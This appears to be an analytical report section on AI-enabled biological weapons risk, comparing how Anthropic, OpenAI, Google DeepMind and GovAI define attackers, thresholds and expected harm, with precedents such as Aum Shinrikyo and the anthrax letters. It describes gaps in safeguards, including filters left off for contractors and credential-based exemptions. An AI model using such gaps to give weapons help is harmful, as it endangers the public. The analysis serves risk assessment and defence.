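Most tests and safeguards have not been built around people like the scientists in Anthropic's cases. In the toxin cases, trained researchers used a general-purpose model for computational design, which does not fit the old division between chatbots for novices and design tools for experts. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that AI agents that write software are weakening that division.

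*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 national security specialists. Seventy per cent thought AI already meaningfully increased, or would increase within two to three years, the risk that someone would develop a biological weapon. They saw the main threat as AI lowering the barrier for less skilled groups and states.

Anthropic's cases do not refute them. The company says that open malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated user, and its classifier is designed to stop such people. A virologist who works with Claude for weeks makes a better case study than a novice whose first question the classifier blocks. Novices do ask such questions, since most of the ChatGPT users were apparently not specialists. Neither company has published figures that allow the two groups to be compared.

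The cases show that trained people with laboratories and state funding are willing to break rules to get these models. Such people have already overcome the obstacles that stopped most novices in Active Site's trial. For this group, Anthropic separately tests whether a model could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to create a new biological or chemical weapon. It concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that this is probably right, but says that the judgement depends too heavily on a few human experts.

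It is hard to tell how much the models helped the five groups of scientists, because Anthropic could read their conversations but could not observe their laboratory work, and it had no comparison group working without AI. An application that Claude drafted in an hour might have taken a researcher weeks, but the time saved is little indication of whether the experiments would succeed. None of the five cases involved Anthropic's most powerful models, Fable and Mythos, so the cases are also weak evidence of what those models could do for an expert.

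Anthropic now thinks the only safe way to allow the most advanced biological work is to limit access to users it has vetted, and Weber wants the same. Vetting would keep out anonymous accounts and most novices. It would do less against the danger Anthropic illustrates with Biopreparat, whose scientists held posts at real institutes and could honestly have said they were working on vaccines. A company could exclude such people only by refusing whole institutions or countries, but most of the research Anthropic found in its 30-day search was ordinary civilian science.

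## How AI risk assessments use the historical record

An AI company must decide whom it is guarding against before choosing which requests to block or which users to vet. Past attacks and weapons programmes shape that decision. Some of the numbers in published risk estimates also come from them, though fewer than one might expect.

### Anthropic's assumed attackers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) has separate threat models for known and novel weapons. For known weapons, Anthropic assumes the attackers are individuals or small groups with limited resources and perhaps an undergraduate science degree. It uses history only briefly here, noting that terrorists have used chemical and biological weapons but that such attacks have been "rare with limited casualties".

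No terrorist has ever started an epidemic that spread from person to person, so Anthropic bases the possible scale of the damage on natural pandemics instead. It cites estimates that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion and that the Black Death killed 30 per cent of Europe's population. But these pandemics are famous because they spread, and a deliberate release might infect almost nobody. An assessor who uses their death tolls also needs to estimate the chance that an outbreak spreads.

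Anthropic prioritizes agents that could cause a pandemic. It argues that a chemical attacker would need many smaller attacks to do comparable damage, which would give the authorities a chance to notice the early ones. Aum Shinrikyo's record supports only part of this argument. The sect's sarin attacks did far less damage than a pandemic would, but the Japanese police failed to prevent the Tokyo subway attack even though it came almost nine months after the deaths in Matsumoto.

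Anthropic also assumes that a non-expert would need months to make a biological weapon and would have to ask an AI system dozens of questions. It therefore worries most about failures that would give someone reliable help for a long time. This assumption fits the historical record, since even well-funded programmes took years, but Anthropic admits that a single long session might be enough for some people.

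For novel weapons, Anthropic assumes "moderately resourced" attackers, such as teams with expert backing, who want to cause far more damage than COVID-19 did. As evidence that secret programmes exist, it cites the US State Department's 2025 compliance findings, in which the department accuses Russia and North Korea of running them.

Those findings are about states, so they are weak evidence about moderately resourced teams. GovAI cites estimates that the Soviet Union spent about $35 billion on biological weapons, compared with $80 million for Iraq and $30 million for South Africa. It puts Aum's spending on all its unconventional weapons at about $60 million in today's money. A moderately resourced team would be more like Iraq, South Africa or Aum than the Soviet Union. Iraq filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents but is not known to have used them, and neither South Africa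 nor Aum is known to have produced a biological weapon that could cause mass casualties. The State Department does not claim that Russia or North Korea is trying to make something worse than a natural pandemic.

In February Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel weapons low, "but with substantial uncertainty". It applied both ratings to its own models and to a world in which every AI developer had similar models and safeguards. It did not give a probability for either rating.

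The rating for known weapons relied heavily on safeguards, while the rating for novel weapons relied on the limits of Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model. Anthropic relied on those limits because its safeguards did not target all the relevant research and it feared that blocking that research would hold back medicine. In one trial, experts using the model made an average of 5.6 critical errors in a laboratory plan, and Anthropic had decided beforehand that 1.8 or more would be reassuring. A more capable model could overturn the rating for novel weapons even if the historical evidence stayed the same.

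### The August revision

Anthropic published its next assessment on 14 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company also raised its February rating for known weapons from very low to low. It did so because it had discovered that its biological filters had not covered about 50,000 contractors for eleven months, not because of new evidence about terrorists. A review of the contractors' conversations found no clearly concerning misuse.

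*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) notes that the rating for novel weapons stayed low, but Anthropic changed the threshold behind it. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, Anthropic might have had to conclude that its models had crossed the threshold.

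The August assessment also estimated probabilities for the novel-weapons threat model. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic gave each potential attacker a 1 to 10 per cent chance of making a serious attempt, and each attempt a 1 to 10 per cent chance of producing something much worse than COVID-19. It then estimated a 5 to 20 per cent chance per decade that someone would use the finished weapon or release it by accident.

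Multiplying these ranges gives a chance between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each attacker. The overall range Mowshowitz reports, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, is ten times higher, which would fit about ten potential attackers. The upper figure equals about 0.2 per cent a year.

Mowshowitz thinks these estimates are too low. He points out that Anthropic itself believes secret programmes are probably operating, which is hard to reconcile with a 1 to 10 per cent chance of an attempt. One answer is that a government can run a biological weapons programme without trying to make anything worse than a natural pandemic. Curran and Eyal think a weapon that severe would be useless to a government.

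Mowshowitz's argument about accidents is stronger. The expanded Soviet programme had one known lethal leak, at Sverdlovsk, in about twenty years. That is only one case, from an unusually large programme, but it suggests that the risk of release could exceed 20 per cent per decade. He also objects to treating 0.2 per cent a year as the high end, because the whole model could be wrong.

### OpenAI's and Google's thresholds

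The table takes OpenAI's thresholds from the April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's from the September 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework.

| Company and level | Assumed actor | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background | Significant help with a potentially catastrophic weapon |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Moderately resourced teams | Replacing scarce human expertise |
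| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Meaningful help with a known threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or an AI system working without people | Enabling a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole engineering process |
| Google, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Severe additional expected harm in set scenarios |

All three companies worry about people with little training or money, but they define this group differently. OpenAI defines its novice by knowledge and Google defines its actor by resources, so a rich sect without biologists would fit OpenAI's description better than Google's. OpenAI's Critical level refers to experts without specifying their employer, so it could cover both a disgruntled employee of a vaccine laboratory and a scientist in a state programme, although the safeguards against them would be very different.

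OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, so the baseline stays fixed as AI improves. If it compared each new model with the previous year's chatbots, every model might look like a small advance.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds concern what a model can do, so a model can cross them even if nobody ever tries to misuse it. Google's threshold refers to expected harm, so Google also has to judge how often people would try to misuse the model and how often they would succeed. The historical record therefore matters more for Google's threshold, at least in principle.

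Companies often turn these descriptions into test scores. In its 2025 planning trial, Anthropic treated a 2.8-fold improvement as the sign that a model needed stronger safeguards. Claude Opus 4 reached 2.53-fold, and Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway because it could no longer rule out the need for them. The precaution was sensible, but it is not obvious how many deaths a 2.8-fold improvement represents, or whether 2.53-fold is much safer.

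### Attempts, successes and deaths

An assessor can turn a test score into an estimate of harm by applying the formula of attempts, success rate and severity to each type of actor and adding up the results:

Expected yearly deaths = sum over actor types of (attempts per year × chance of success × deaths per success)

The following figures are invented to show how it works. Suppose that small groups make 0.5 serious attempts a year, each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, and each success kills one million people:

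0.5 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 5,000 expected deaths a year

If AI doubled the chance of success to 2 per cent, the figure would be 10,000. In either case, nobody would die in most years, because the deaths would come from very rare disasters.

Eighty years without a successful attack would provide little evidence about whether each attempt had a 1 per cent or a 2 per cent chance of success. With 40 attempts over that period, the chance that all of them failed would be 67 per cent at the lower rate (0.99 to the power of 40) and 45 per cent at the higher one. Someone who initially considered the two rates equally likely should still give the higher one a probability of 40 per cent. A decade without a successful attack after the arrival of AI would be even less informative, since it would have a probability of 95 per cent at the lower rate and 90 per cent at the higher one.

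Suppose there is also a trained insider who makes an attempt once in 50 years, with a 20 per cent chance of success and the same death toll. That adds 0.02 × 0.2 × 1,000,000, or 4,000 deaths a year, for a total of 9,000. Doubling only the small groups' chance of success would raise the total to 14,000, and doubling only the insider's would raise it to 13,000. A company that tested only how much its models help novices would miss the second increase, so the sum needs to include both types of actor.

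### GovAI's estimate for lone attackers

The most detailed public attempt to fill in such a formula is a 2025 GovAI paper by Luca Righetti, which Anthropic cites in its February assessment. Righetti considers only individuals or groups of up to five people who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. He counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it spreads between people and causes more than 10,000 deaths within three years. Bruce Ivins is one of his examples of a lone attacker, although the anthrax letters did not cause an epidemic. The model excludes Aum because more than five members worked on its weapons.

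Righetti estimates how many people have enough money, how many of them could make a known virus in a laboratory, and how many could also overcome practical obstacles and avoid the police. He then estimates how many would try each year, how likely a release is to become an epidemic, and how many people would die. The AI scenario in the table assumes a future system that gives effective help with both laboratory work and planning.

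| | Laboratory biologists with doctorates | Other science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share with the laboratory skill, without AI | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Same share with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Number per million who would try each year, without AI | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Same number with AI | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

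Righetti's central estimate is that AI would raise the yearly chance of such an epidemic from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90 per cent ranges for the yearly chance are wide, from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent without AI and from 0.15 to 13 per cent with it, so the central estimate with AI lies inside the range without it. If AI could also help people identify dangerous new viruses, he estimates 50,000 deaths a year.

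He assumes that one release in five would become an epidemic, so his central estimates imply roughly one release every 130 years without AI and one every 19 years with it. The historical record contains no such attack, which is consistent with the first figure but also with many others.

Science and engineering graduates without a laboratory doctorate account for well over half the risk in the AI scenario because there are so many of them, so a small change in what they can do has a large effect on the model's estimate. The scenario also assumes that people without doctorates are both more skilled and twice as likely to try. Without that doubling, the estimated risk in the AI scenario would fall by more than a third.

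The model draws on history mainly through case studies of how terrorists behave. Righetti used bomb plots, attempted biological attacks and a survey to estimate how long plotters keep going. He concluded that about half give up each time the effort doubles. Of those who put in one month, about a third would last three months and 8 per cent would last a year. As a rough check, he compared these figures with data on diets, New Year's resolutions and gym membership. If he is right, few plotters would persist long enough to acquire the skills without AI, so AI would have to help people who would otherwise quit after a few months.

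Righetti acknowledges that gym members are an odd proxy for terrorists, but records of their behavior exist. He gives the evidence a low rating for laboratory success, for the number of people who would try, and for the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the result depends on multiplying all three. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* mentions estimates that only 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access, whereas GovAI's central estimate of the number who could do the work without AI is 89,000. The difference is well within the model's range of uncertainty.

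Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the paper and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, and the number of deaths they expected rose from 2,000 to 8,000. The similarity between their estimates and the paper's gives the paper only limited support, because people who review an analysis may anchor on its numbers.

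Even the difference between 8,000 and 14,000 could affect a company's decision. Righetti values the additional 12,000 deaths in his estimate at about $100 billion and notes that this would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. At the same value per death, the reviewers' additional 6,000 deaths would come to about $50 billion, which would not meet that definition.

The headline figures are also medians, which understate expected deaths when a few extreme outcomes dominate, so a company estimating expected harm should use the average instead. Righetti's range without AI is 146 to 35,000 deaths a year. If the uncertainty is roughly lognormal, meaning the estimate is as likely to be ten times too low as ten times too high, the average would be about 8,000 deaths a year, four times the median.

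Righetti's estimate for the AI scenario applies only if a laboratory experiment shows that AI enables an extra ten in every 100 science graduates to complete the full process of making a virus. No trial has yet shown this. In Active Site's trial, which used harmless tasks and 2025 models, AI did not raise the completion rate. If a future trial does find an increase, companies could use GovAI's paper as a starting point for judging what the result means.

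### What experts forecast

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then revised their estimates for several hypothetical advances in AI. The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3 per cent a year, and 1.5 per cent if language models reached certain capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

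That condition has probably been met, because models have since outscored every individual expert on SecureBio's knowledge tests. This does not necessarily mean the risk is now 1.5 per cent, because the experts made their forecasts before Active Site's trial showed that novices with access to a high-scoring model could still fail in the laboratory. When the Forecasting Research Institute showed forecasters those results, most lowered their estimates for 2028 slightly. The superforecasters had predicted the trial's outcome more accurately than the biosecurity and virology experts.

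The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* also reports that survey participants expected the risk to fall back close to the baseline if two safeguards were combined. AI companies would have to keep their most advanced models private and protect them against misuse, and major economies would have to make DNA suppliers screen customers and orders. Governments had not fully adopted these policies, so the forecast is evidence of what specialists expect rather than of what the measures achieve.

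Righetti set some of the inputs to GovAI's estimate using answers from the 46 experts and 22 forecasters in this survey. Anthropic then cited his paper as preliminary evidence that AI could materially increase the likelihood of attacks. The survey, the estimate and Anthropic's citation should therefore not count as independent evidence.

The numbers also cover different events. GovAI counts only epidemics caused by lone attackers, with a threshold of 10,000 deaths. The survey uses a threshold of 100,000 deaths but covers any human-caused epidemic, which could include one caused by an accident or a state attack.

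Nobody will be able to check either forecast soon, because ten years without such an epidemic would be likely under both. The chance would be 97 per cent if the true rate were 0.3 per cent a year, and 86 per cent if it were 1.5 per cent. Righetti notes that two scholars of nuclear terrorism, Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, had earlier used similar models and reached vastly different conclusions.

Opinions about the size of the risk have also varied. In a 2022 forecasting tournament with 169 participants, both experts and superforecasters considered biology less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or human extinction, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. In a 2005 survey by Senator Richard Lugar, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50 per cent. Al-Qaeda in Iraq's chlorine bombs arguably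 count as such an attack, but they were not the kind of disaster people had in mind. Surveys are most useful for showing which assumptions divide experts, and much less useful for choosing between estimates such as 0.3 and 1.5 per cent.

### Choosing a precedent

People who doubt that AI will make much difference often cite Aum Shinrikyo. They argue that if a sect with tens of millions of dollars to spend on weapons could not make a biological one, a student with a chatbot seems unlikely to do so. People who are more worried reply that Aum lacked the expertise that AI now provides. Both sides tend to favour measures that keep materials and practical skills away from small groups. The Belfer Center, for example, recommends a central system for screening DNA orders and a federal licence for sensitive laboratory equipment, with checks on buyers and a record of each transfer.

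Aum's history also supports a less technical response, which is earlier policing. Police action over the sect's other crimes might have stopped it regardless of what its scientists knew. AI companies could help police act earlier by reporting dangerous users.

Order screening would do little to stop an insider like the probable sender of the anthrax letters. Background checks, supervision and careful records at laboratories would help more. AI companies might increase the risk if they treated credentials as proof of good intentions. In February 2026 Anthropic exempted some vetted users from its biological filters, including employees of a life sciences company, which could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and government users with security clearances.

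Bruce Ivins's government job and security clearance would have made him a strong candidate for an exemption. Anthropic considers abuse of these exemptions unlikely but not implausible, and it monitors exempt commercial customers. A company that used the anthrax letters as its main precedent would put more effort into monitoring trusted users, while one that used Aum would concentrate on keeping strangers out.

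Brent and McKelvey use Anders Breivik as their precedent, because he taught himself enough chemistry to build a large bomb. On this view, written guidance can take a determined beginner most of the way to a weapon, so companies should restrict what their models explain to anyone they have not vetted. Breivik's case is the precedent that most favours strict filters, but it is also the furthest from biology.

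A state program like Biopreparat calls for different measures, because filters that look for malicious questions would catch few scientists who do not know what their work is for. A company worried about states would refuse service to whole institutions or countries and protect its models from theft by foreign intelligence services. Governments would put more effort into verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention.

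Anthropic cites findings about state programmes in its threat model for novel weapons, but in February it designed its security to stop most thieves other than states and sophisticated insiders. Mowshowitz complains that the standard was unchanged in August. According to WDBO, a Florida broadcaster, Anthropic said that it directed the safeguards on its 2025 models mostly at novices because those models could not meaningfully help sophisticated users. That was reasonable for weak models, but it becomes harder to defend as models improve.

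Anthropic and GovAI worry most about an attack with a contagious disease, but none of these precedents is one. Aum and the sender of the letters used agents that do not spread between people, Breivik used explosives, and the Soviet Union prepared smallpox as a weapon but is not known to have used it. The precedents are therefore better evidence about the people and organisations involved than about how many people a contagious attack would kill.

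Some measures would be useful whichever historical case a future attack resembles. The Belfer Center recommends wider monitoring of wastewater and air, and a system that combines the results with hospital data to detect outbreaks early. These would help after a release by a sect, an insider or a state, and during a natural outbreak. They would not prevent an attack, and they would help less against a toxin, which can kill its victims before any pattern appears in the data.
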